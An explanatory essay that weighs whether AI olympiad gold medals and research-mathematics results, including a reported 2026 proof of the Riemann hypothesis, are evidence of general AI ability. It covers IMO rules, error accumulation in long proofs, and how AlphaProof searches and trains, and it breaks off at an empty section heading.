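# Olympiad Gold Medals and Research Mathematics as Evidence of General AI Ability

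## What olympiads and research mathematics are, and what generality would mean

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than 110 countries write proofs for six hard problems. Research mathematics is the work of finding and settling questions that have no published answer. Computer scientists use both to assess artificial intelligence. In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks on that year's IMO problems (GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof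 a day later.

Pocket calculators have been better than people at long division for half a century, and nobody takes that as a sign of wider intelligence. Whether an olympiad medal or a proof of a famous theorem is better evidence of ability outside mathematics depends on what the task demands and how the system did it.

### How the IMO works

The first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took place in Romania in 1959, with seven countries. Each country now sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university; 666 took part in 2026. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, every participating country except the host may propose up to six problems with solutions. The proposals should be new, and no other contest may have used them. A committee in the host country chooses a shortlist. The Jury, made up mainly of the national team leaders, then picks the six contest problems,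 and any leader who already knows a shortlisted problem must say so. The 2026 problems came from Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan.

The problems cover four areas of school mathematics: algebra (equations, functions and inequalities), combinatorics (counting and arranging objects), geometry, and number theory (the properties of whole numbers). Contestants get three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours a day and only writing and drawing instruments. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, the problems are meant to get harder in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day starts with an accessible problem and ends with a very hard one. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that problems 1 and 4 might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while 3 and 6 are sometimes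 very difficult even for professionals.

Every solution has to be a proof, an argument that establishes the claim in all cases. It earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, and a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one. The contestant's team leaders and coordinators, who are markers provided by the host country, read each script separately against an agreed scheme, then meet to settle the score. If they cannot agree, the dispute can go up to the Jury. The procedure is laborious because proofs in ordinary prose, including those written by AI systems, need human judges, and judges differ.

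Medals have no fixed pass mark, and the Jury sets the boundaries after the marking. The rules allow medals for at most half the contestants, unless two-thirds of the Jury agree to exceed that. They also call for gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Myers explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026) that since 2015 the Jury has debated the boundaries using charts that show how many medals each choice would produce but hide the actual scores, so that leaders are less able to vote for boundaries that favour their own students.

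The cutoffs therefore change from year to year. Gold required 35 points in 2025, when 72 students won it, and 29 in 2026, when 55 did. Four perfect solutions earn 28 points, one short of the 2026 cutoff. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) include a contestant who won gold with exactly 29 points, from four perfect solutions and one point on problem 6, with none on problem 3.

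A "gold level" score places an AI system among roughly the top tenth of that year's contestants, but it doesn't show which problems the system solved. Epoch AI also pointed out that people and AI systems find different problems hard, while only the human scores set the cutoff for gold. If most of a year's problems were hard for the contestants but easy for AI systems, the cutoff would be low and an AI system could easily reach it.

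### The cycle of research

Unlike olympiad contestants, researchers are not given six questions and a deadline. *First Proof* (2026), an experiment that tested AI systems on mathematicians' own unpublished problems, divides research into creating and selecting questions, developing theories and definitions to approach them, and finding answers with rigorous proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a loop of discovery, proof and refutation, in which researchers often revisit earlier steps.

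The loop usually starts with examples. Someone colouring maps notices that four colours always seem to be enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. The observation becomes a conjecture when it is stated for every possible map, because it is then a precise claim that people have reason to believe but have not proved. At this point the mathematician may need new definitions. A good name for a concept lets other people understand and use it. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston gives the example of the word "group", which replaced a clumsy phrase about systems of substitutions satisfying certain conditions.

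The mathematician then tries to prove the conjecture, often without success. Sometimes they find a counterexample, a single case that breaks the conjecture, and go back to look for a better question. When somebody does find a proof, others have to check it. Thurston describes specialists sharing a new result first in a conversation of a few minutes, then in an hour's talk, then in a paper of 15 or 20 pages that takes hours or days to read. Journals send the paper to referees, experts who look for mistakes before publication. Even referees could not fully certify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, because it relied so heavily on computation. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) recounts that a large collaboration responded by writing a complete formal proof.

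Thurston thought the purpose of mathematics was to understand it, not to accumulate theorems. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour conjecture in 1976 with a massive computation, and the result was controversial. Thurston thought this was mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt that it was. On this view, much of the mathematical work can remain even after a proof has settled the question.

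Proving is, however, the part of the cycle that outsiders can most easily grade. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) regard discovering conjectures, definitions and frameworks as at least as important as proof. They tested proofs because, as of June 2026, they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well an AI system makes such discoveries. Much of the evidence about AI in research mathematics also favors proofs, and a system that has proved a series of theorems could be strong or weak at the rest of the work.

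### The technology

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. With further training, it can answer questions and write computer programs and proofs.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of further training in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for arithmetic and algebra, because a program can instantly compare a final answer with the correct one. Proofs written in prose are less suited to it, since a person or a program has to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

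Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training. A model can use more of it by reasoning longer, or by drafting many solutions and keeping the best. Two systems with the same score may have used very different amounts.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. People write definitions, statements and proofs in it, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks them mechanically (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). They can build on Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate material. Because every check depends on the kernel, the Lean developer Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) recommends also running proofs through several independent checkers, since a bug in one would probably not be in the others.

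A proof checked in Lean is as close to certain as mathematics gets, but it proves only the formal statement. Experts still have to confirm that this statement is the intended one, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody carelessly defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof of a theorem that is true but unrelated to Goldbach's conjecture.

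### Three claims that a success might support

Generality here means ability across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, without anyone building the system for each. Success in mathematics could be evidence of generality or only of some narrower ability, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the two.

The *narrow claim* is that the system is good at the task in question, such as solving IMO problems. The *mathematical claim* is that it is good at mathematics, including branches that school contests never cover and the parts of research that come before a proof. The *general claim* is that it is capable in many fields and could also draft a contract, plan an experiment or find out why a factory keeps producing faulty parts.

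A result can show conclusively that an AI system is good at one task without showing that it has general ability. Earlier AI systems beat people at Go and poker, but their developers had trained them specifically for those games, as Axios noted in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Similarly, within mathematics, Epoch AI gave little weight to a Google program for olympiad geometry, arguing that such a specialised system in such a constrained domain reveals little about general AI.

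People sometimes claim generality for a training method instead of a system. A program that can only prove theorems lacks general ability, but its success might still show that its training method would produce comparable skill in other fields. This is a prediction about future systems, and it needs its own evidence that the method does not depend on something peculiar to mathematics.

### Why sceptics and believers both watched mathematics

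The 2025 gold-level results appealed to people who see them as evidence of general AI ability because of the type of system that achieved them. Axios stressed that OpenAI and Google had used general-purpose models, the kind they also train for language, coding and science, and that these could now outperform systems tuned by hand for one task. The Independent reported that both companies presented the results as a step towards general-purpose models with human-level intelligence.

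Sceptics, by contrast, watched because they suspected that the models were recombining their training data or winning by sheer quantity of search. Liu describes earlier mathematical AI somewhat similarly, as a learned model pruning a search tree within a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, while a program checked each candidate. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI saw a lack of creativity in all AI systems and asked how far they could generalise beyond their training data. The further they could, it wrote, the more likely AI-driven breakthroughs would become "in all sorts of fields".

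Mathematics looked like a fair test of whether models could do more than repeat familiar patterns. The problems are supposed to be new, so recall alone should not be enough. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. The work takes long, careful reasoning but no laboratory or physical skill. Mathematics also divided sceptics from believers more clearly than most other fields, because sceptics had to expect models to fail on unfamiliar proofs and believers had to expect them to succeed eventually.

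But the feature that makes mathematics easy to grade also makes it easy to train on. Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can score millions of attempts quickly and reliably, and much of mathematics comes close to that, unlike diplomacy or hospital management. AI systems may therefore excel at mathematics because it suits current methods unusually well, in which case success there would be a poor guide to success elsewhere. It could instead be a good guide, if habits such as checking one's own work and abandoning a dead end carry over to almost anything, but a contest score alone can't establish either possibility.

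### How much a result can show

A result supports a hypothesis only so far as the result is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. To update a belief, one states it as odds and multiplies by the ratio:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

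Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general ability, which is odds of 1 to 4. The system then reaches gold level. The observer believes that a generally able system would do so 90% of the time, and one with only strong contest technique 60% of the time. Multiplying the odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, gives 1.5 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 27%.

Suppose instead that the system solves a problem for which routine technique is nearly useless. The observer gives a generally able system a 50% chance of doing this and the other kind a 5% chance. The ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 4, and the probability that the system is generally able rises to about 71%. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds more widely. Under either hypothesis, solving such a problem is less likely than winning gold, but it is much stronger evidence of general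 ability because it has so few other explanations.

Epoch AI's forecast for the 2025 IMO follows the same reasoning without the arithmetic. It gave AlphaProof, Google's specialised theorem-proving system, a 70% chance of gold. Almost all of that probability came from a scenario in which the system solved problems by tedious case analysis, and Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance of impressive creativity. It concluded that a gold medal from AlphaProof "might tell us nothing". A language model did reach gold level that summer, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treated the performance of Google's model as realising potential already visible in earlier models. Anyone who had seen that potential had less to learn from the medal.

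Selective publication also weakens evidence. Epoch AI noted that Google might release AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive. If a company tries many systems on many contests and announces only the best outcome, the public will probably hear of a success whether or not any of the systems has the ability being tested, so the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1. A test avoids this problem if its organisers commit in advance to publishing every result.

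Hardly anyone doubts that a generally able system could win an olympiad gold or prove a new theorem. Most disputes over AI and mathematics are about the denominator of the ratio, which reflects how easily a system without general ability could do the same by partly recalling a solution from its training data, running a vast search, or relying on undisclosed guidance from a mathematician. The answer depends a great deal on the kind of problem.

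## How a contest problem differs from a research problem

Any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. To see why, pick one of the six, Anna. Of the other five, at least three know Anna or at least three do not. Suppose three know her. If any two of those three know each other, they and Anna all know one another. If no two do, the three are all strangers. The same argument works if three do not know Anna, with knowing and not knowing swapped.

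By 2024, after decades of work, mathematicians had shown only that the number of people needed to guarantee five mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers is between 43 and 46. A group of 43 people contains 903 pairs, so there are 2^903 possible patterns of acquaintance, and nobody had found a short argument like the one about Anna.

Both questions belong to Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that become unavoidable in large enough structures. Gowers (2011) took examples from this field in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?* because it contains both olympiad and research problems. Most research needs university-level concepts that the IMO leaves out, but Gowers thought the more fundamental differences had nothing to do with subject matter. Many of them come from work that the organisers do before the contest. Contestants do not need to be able to do this work themselves,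 which gives a system without general ability another way to succeed.

### What the contest supplies

Contestants know that a solution exists, but researchers do not, as *Problem Solving and Research* (Khovanova and Stanley, 2009) warns students who are good at competitions. Researchers have to divide their effort between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample, and they make progress even when they find out that an idea fails. Knowing that a solution exists helps a computer at least as much as a person. A system can keep generating attempts at an IMO problem because one of them can succeed, whereas a thousand failures on a research problem may mean that the statement is false, that the methods are inadequate, or just that the system needed another attempt.

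Mathematicians disagree about how much this difference matters when contests are used as preparation for research. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), many argue that guaranteed answers encourage the wrong mindset. Jacob Tsimerman disagrees. He got full marks at the 2004 IMO and won the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, in 2026. He thinks contests teach people to sit with one problem for hours while almost certainly stuck, as researchers do.

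A contest problem has a short solution, usually a page or two, that uses school-level tools. Contestants know this, so they can drop any approach that starts to need ten pages or an unfamiliar theory. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that contest problems involve a very constrained set of techniques, while no finite set is enough for research.

The restriction to school mathematics also saves people years of study, but it helps a language model much less because the model has already trained on textbooks and papers from every field. Litt thought the models of the time had more knowledge than any human in some subjects but did less with it than a graduate student with the same knowledge would. On problems in algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations), they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added a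 step or two of reasoning.

Contestants also receive a precise question. Research often starts from something vaguer, and Khovanova and Stanley give the example of noticing that most terms in a sequence end in 9 and wondering why. Turning that observation into a statement somebody could prove may be a large part of the work, and deciding whether the question is worth pursuing is a further matter of taste. A researcher who seems to have refuted a statement may have made a discovery, whereas a contestant who seems to have done so knows there is a mistake somewhere, because the contest committee already has a solution.

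Contest and research problems also differ in how long people have to solve them. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, while research takes months or years. Litt first heard of one problem at a talk in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had proved only in 2023. A contest cannot include a problem like that. Still, time is a poor measure of difficulty, and Litt doesn't much like using it. A professional might take longer over an IMO problem than a well-trained teenager, and 90 minutes doesn't mean the same thing for a contestant as it does for an AI system that runs hundreds of attempts in parallel.

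Past contest problems make excellent practice material. *Advice for young mathematicians* directs students to a website with more than 25,000 competition problems, many with discussions of their solutions. Tsimerman practised olympiad problems for five hours a day after school. AI developers can train models on the same kind of material, and methods that worked one year often work again in another. The research literature is far larger, but its papers mostly present finished arguments and leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, which someone learning to do research would most need to see.

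Finally, contest marking takes only days, because the markers have a solution and an agreed scheme. Avigad's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* recounts that Thomas Hales waited more than four years for the referees of his Kepler proof to begin work in earnest. Even a short proof takes a while to check if it is unfamiliar. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl imagines receiving one from a stranger and having to study every line for hours to find out whether it is brilliant or nonsense. Quick marking is far more important for AI systems than for contestants, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt.

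### Litt's five obstacles

Two days after the 2025 IMO closed, while gold-level AI results were in the news, Litt (2025) wrote that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not in clear view. He suggested five obstacles to high-quality autonomous research: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and lack of training data. He didn't claim to be sure of the list and said some of the obstacles might already have been overcome.

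Alpöge and Claude proved it sixteen months later, in November 2026, and the joint statement on the Lean community blog certified their proof. Litt had changed his mind well before then. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as expecting to lose a bet that AI systems would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 by 2030. His list is still a useful account of what a system had to overcome, though some of its five arguments are much better than others.

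A long research project produces more notes, calculations and dead ends than fit in a model's context, the text it can work with at once. Mathematicians cannot keep a 100-page proof in mind either, but once they have proved a lemma, an intermediate result, they need only its statement. A model can do the same. Limited context is a more serious obstacle when the work involves a new concept. Litt described how mathematicians "make friends" with an unfamiliar object by playing with examples for months. He thought a model could read the paper defining the object but would need retraining to become that familiar with it.

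Planning is the hardest of the five to dismiss. Someone has to decide which lemmas to prove, and in a contest there are few to choose from because the solution is short. More context or greater accuracy does not enable a system to identify which intermediate result will be useful.

The argument from unclear rewards is weaker than it looks for proving precisely stated conjectures, but strong for the rest of research. A proposed proof of such a conjecture is either right or wrong, and researchers can often check it in Lean. However, a system that never finds a correct proof has no successes to learn from. Definitions, theories and questions have no such test, and their value may take decades to become clear.

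Scarce data probably explains why AI systems are better at some branches of mathematics than others. Litt found them weak in algebraic geometry but strong on inequalities, where developers can easily generate examples and test them with a program. A system may still do well where examples are few, because reinforcement learning lets it produce its own attempts. OpenAI was working on this before the 2025 contest. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a three-person team that set out to train a model to think for hours and write proofs.

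Litt also remarked that many of the same obstacles stop AI from doing other jobs. If so, a system that overcame them in mathematics should be able to do much other work, and research results would be strong evidence of general ability. But mathematics offers ways around these obstacles that most jobs do not. Mathematical work is easier to grade, and people can reduce six months of it to a lemma that colleagues can use without knowing how it was reached. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* considers a world in which AI can prove or disprove within hours anything a human could settle in ten years, while relatively little other work is automated.

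### The arithmetic of long arguments

The remaining obstacle on Litt's list, consistency, can be modeled simply. Suppose that every step of a proof depends on the one before, and that a solver gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* steps are right is then *p*^*n*. If *p* is 99%, the solver gets 20 steps in a row right 82% of the time, but gets 500 in a row right only 0.7% of the time. A solver could therefore do very well on olympiad problems and still almost always fail at a long research proof.

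Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without error falls to one half:

number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement that would hardly show on a short test allows tasks ten times as long.

The same calculation gives an absurd result when applied to people. If errors simply accumulate, a long proof should leave us less certain than an ordinary belief. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces this problem to the philosopher David Hume and quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who called himself "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes". Yet mathematicians do prove long theorems, so at least one assumption in the calculation must be wrong.

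Assuming that reliability stays constant from step to step is too generous to some AI systems. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the open models tested had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness.

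The calculation also assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake, which is too harsh on almost any solver. With a perfect checker after every step, a solver who is right 99% of the time would need only about 505 attempts to complete 500 steps. Imperfect checking also makes an enormous difference. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability of choosing correctly is

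*p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If a solver is right 99% of the time, a lead of two votes cuts its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 9,800. The table below shows the effect on a whole argument. The second row assumes that the solver redoes every rejected step and that the checker never rejects a correct one.

| Checking after each step | All 20 steps hold | All 500 steps hold |
|---|---|---|
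| None | 82% | 0.7% |
| A checker that catches nine errors in ten | 98% | 60% |
| Voting, with a lead of two | 99.8% | 95% |
| Voting, with a lead of three | 99.998% | 99.95% |

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes more than a million moves at this size. Their system made no errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a related success with MD5, a scrambling function in which one wrong digit ruins the output. Repeating the arithmetic and comparing the answers kept a chain of 196 steps exact.

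These tasks are easier than mathematics in two respects. Voting removes random slips, but it can't correct a misconception, because every copy of the model will vote for the same wrong answer. And Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into steps in advance, which nobody can do for an unsolved conjecture. Checking can also get worse as the work gets longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judged individual steps taken by AI agents using software tools. Their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower in the longest quarter of the runs, although one model's accuracy stayed fairly steady when it reasoned first.

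A proof is more like a network of claims than a chain, because a mathematician who has reached a claim by two separate routes can still believe it if one of them fails. Viteri and DeDeo mapped 48 computer-assisted proofs and four human texts as networks, then modelled how confidence would spread through them. They coded Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as 142 claims, and with an error rate of 1% per step, the average belief in the theorem was 94%. A chain of 142 steps with the same error rate would hold only 24% of the time. This is a model of belief, though, and people can be confident in a proof that is wrong. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) argues from one careful reviewer's experience that about a third of published mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem.

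The 500-step calculation shows that AI systems, like people, cannot do research without catching their mistakes. It does not show that they cannot do research at all. It also explains why an olympiad score can miss an important weakness, because a solver that could not find its errors would still get through most 20-step proofs.

### What contest scores predict in people

Many famous mathematicians won olympiad medals, but we can learn little from them about everyone else who competed. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) followed all 4,710 people whose last IMO was between 1981 and 2000. They matched the contestants' scores with later doctorates, and with publications and citations up to 2015. They compared people who had competed in the same year and adjusted for country.

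Each extra point out of 42 was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. Ten points would correspond to roughly 30% more papers. Among the 1,023 contestants with mathematics doctorates, each point was still associated with about 2% more papers and 4% more citations, so the pattern was not only due to who stayed in mathematics. Points on the harder problems, 3 and 6, were better predictors than points on the others.

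The economists also tested whether success itself helped, perhaps by building confidence or creating opportunities. They compared contestants just above a medal cutoff with those just below it, who had almost the same score but a lesser medal or none. The higher medal made no detectable difference, so they concluded that scores reflect an underlying talent, which could come from practice as well as innate ability.

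This is good evidence that olympiad and research ability go together in people, but IMO scores alone explained only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. The figure is low partly because every contestant was already exceptional, and a test predicts less well within such a narrow group than across the population. Opportunity also mattered, as contestants from low-income countries published 35% less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores.

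These findings about people do not automatically apply to AI systems. A high score at 17 predicts research at 35 because the person keeps the curiosity and stubbornness that produced the score and spends the intervening years learning. An AI system doesn't go on learning in this way unless its developers train it further. Developers can also raise its score directly by training it on contest problems far more intensively than any teenager could practise. If the score is a sign of some underlying ability and not its cause, as the medal comparison suggests, raising the score won't necessarily raise the ability.

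Skills also combine differently in AI systems than in people. Litt described the models he had tried as knowing the whole literature of algebraic geometry but being able to reason only one or two steps beyond it, which would be very odd in a person. A system might also do valuable research while failing contest problems that many students solve. To find out whether the correlation holds for AI systems, one would have to compare contest scores and research results across many of them, preferably built in different ways.

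### Whether research breaks down into olympiad-sized steps

The argument for taking olympiad results seriously as evidence about research is roughly that a long proof consists of lemmas, many of which are no harder than an olympiad problem. On this view, a system that can solve olympiad problems, check its work and keep going for long enough should be able to produce a research proof, and the two tasks differ mainly in length.

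Litt told Epoch AI that he very rarely solves a problem with one brilliant idea, and that a new technique is arguably a hundred existing things put together. He also judged the first open problems that AI systems solved to be about as hard as an easy or middling IMO problem. Some celebrated theorems also grew piece by piece. Jonathan Pila had a method for the André–Oort conjecture, which concerns special points on certain geometric spaces, but the method needed a supply of such points. Tsimerman's dissertation combined that method with his own work on producing them to settle an important special case. The full proof took more than another decade and further collaborators.

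The size of the steps in a finished proof is little evidence of how hard it was to choose them. Every proof can be broken into easy steps once somebody has found it. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) divides formal proofs of a couple of dozen IMO problems into 1,329 lemmas, and these could be divided further until each step applied a single rule of logic. Similarly, a beginner could make any of the moves in a chess game, however hard they were to choose.

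A longer proof is harder to find, especially if the solver can't recognise a wrong choice early. Suppose a proof requires ten choices, each among ten plausible lemmas. A solver who can recognise the right lemma each time has to examine at most 100, but one who can judge only the completed proof may have to try ten billion combinations. A contest problem with three such choices has only 1,000 combinations, which a computer could try without any judgement. Lean helps less here than one might expect, because it can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will help prove the theorem.

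Proposing lemmas and proving them can be separate skills. *Decoupling Reasoning from Proving* describes a system in which a general-purpose model suggests lemmas and a specialised one proves them. It solved five IMO problems from after 2000, a set on which no earlier open-source prover had reported any success. Even at olympiad level, then, a good prover may be limited by a lack of useful lemmas to prove.

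Litt said in the interview that he had not yet seen an AI system develop a new technique. In August 2026 the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that a result by Claude on the distribution of primes seemed to provide the "new real idea" that the problem had needed. Someone who thinks research is made of small steps will say that this idea was too. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman sees a pattern in the doubts, recalling that people said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would do contests but never research. Some mathematicians now say that it will never build theories.

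The two sides expect different failures. If research is mostly a long series of olympiad-sized steps, AI systems should fail mainly on problems whose proofs are long. If choosing the steps is a separate difficulty, they should also fail on some problems whose proofs are short and easy to check but depend on a lemma that is very hard to think of.

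## The 2024 silver-level result: formal proof search with AlphaProof

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind programs solved four of that year's six IMO problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), no AI system had reached medal level before. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three of the other five, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved.

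AlphaProof relied almost entirely on tens of millions of practice statements, a great deal of computation, and a checker that rejects every wrong step. People had to translate the contest problems into a formal language before it could work on them. Its results therefore show fairly clearly how far practice, search and checking can take a system without wider abilities.

### How a proof becomes a game

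While somebody writes a proof in Lean, the program keeps a list of goals, which are the statements still to prove and the facts available for proving them. The writer enters a command called a tactic. Lean either rejects it with an error or replaces the goal with whatever remains to be shown, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Here is a tiny goal:

```
n : ℕ
h : n = 3
⊢ n + 1 = 4 ∧ n < 5
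```

In this goal, n is a natural number, h is the name of the assumption that n equals 3, and the statement after the ⊢ sign is what the writer has to prove. The sign ∧ means "and". The tactic `constructor` splits the statement into its two halves, leaving two goals with the same assumptions:

```
⊢ n + 1 = 4
⊢ n < 5
```

The tactic `omega`, which does arithmetic with whole numbers, then proves each half. If the writer had instead begun with `left`, a tactic for choosing one side of an "or", Lean would have returned an error.

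Some tactics accomplish much more than this. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), the *Nature* paper that describes the system, includes AlphaProof's two-tactic proof of problem 2 from the 2020 IMO. The task is to prove that if four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* add up to 1, then (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) × *a*ᵃ × *b*ᵇ × *c*ᶜ × *d*ᵈ is less than 1.

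The first tactic uses a standard inequality about averages from the Mathlib library to show that the product of the four powers is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The second passes this fact to `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, with the cubes of four differences such as *a* − *b* as hints. A hard contest problem can therefore have a Lean proof of only two tactics, but the solver has to find the right two among an unlimited number of possible tactics.

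### Choosing the next tactic

AlphaProof chooses its tactics with a neural network that has three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given the current goal, the network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the goal is. DeepMind based the design on AlphaZero, its earlier program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

The search builds a tree from the original problem. The network suggests six tactics at a time, Lean runs them, and those that work lead to new goals, where the process repeats. The program keeps returning to the branches with the best estimates, but it also gives a bonus to tactics it has rarely tried, so that one promising idea does not take up the whole search. Results deep in the tree change the estimates for the tactics that led there, so an opening tactic that looked good can get a lower estimate after many failures further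 down.

Unlike a chess move, a proof tactic such as `constructor` produces several goals, all of which must be proved. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, the search therefore scores the group by its hardest goal.

AlphaProof learned to evaluate unfinished proofs, at least of the kinds it trained on. Its estimates let it detect a mistaken early step without completing the proof, which made long searches feasible.

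### Practice without worked solutions

DeepMind first trained the network on 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib. Each example paired a goal with the tactic a person used on it. This taught the network the usual tactics, but people have written far too little Lean for a system to learn olympiad mathematics by imitation.

The team therefore created its own practice problems. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, told reporters that they had adapted Google's language model Gemini to translate a million problems from English into Lean (Axios, *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz*, 2024). Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem. The statements came without proofs, which AlphaProof had to find itself.

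Many of the translations were wrong, but this did much less harm than one might expect. If Gemini translated "prime" as "odd", the result was a different but often still useful exercise. If the mistake made the statement false, AlphaProof could practise by disproving it. In half of its training attempts, it tried to disprove the statement rather than prove it.

The training then ran as a loop. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof, Lean checked the result, and the successful steps became new training examples. As the network got better at suggesting tactics, AlphaProof could prove or disprove harder statements. The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper gives the settings the developers used to direct this effort. A statement that AlphaProof could already prove reliably had a thousandth of the weight of one classed as "interesting", and a disproved statement had none. Each failure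 increased the search allowed for the next attempt by 17%, from 250 simulated moves to a limit of 16,000 after about 27 failures.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the test. It generated millions of variants of a single problem and ran the same training loop on them, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. If a problem concerns all pairs of whole numbers, for instance, a variant might cover only pairs of equal numbers. Contestants also try special cases when stuck, but AlphaProof changed its network with every success and ended up with a version specialised for that problem.

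### What more computation achieved

The supplement reports how many past IMO problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation. The unit is time on one TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks, so 500 TPU-days could mean one chip running for 500 days or about 170 chips running for three days.

| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
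|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computation in the last row as in the first. The extra computation almost doubled its success rate in number theory, but AlphaProof still failed on four in five combinatorics problems.

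The figures do not isolate the effect of test-time training, because the runs that used it also had far more computation. Test-time training looks important in algebra, where going from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours of plain search added 8 percentage points, and going on to 50 TPU-days with test-time training added another 15. In number theory, the same two steps added 23 points and then 9. A fair comparison would need 50 TPU-days of plain search.

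AlphaProof also did well on university mathematics, though its results varied widely by subject. Hubert and colleagues tested it on formal versions of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest in North America. With the largest amount of computation, it solved 67% of the number theory problems, 64% of those in analysis (the theory behind calculus) and 39% of those in linear algebra.

### AlphaGeometry 2

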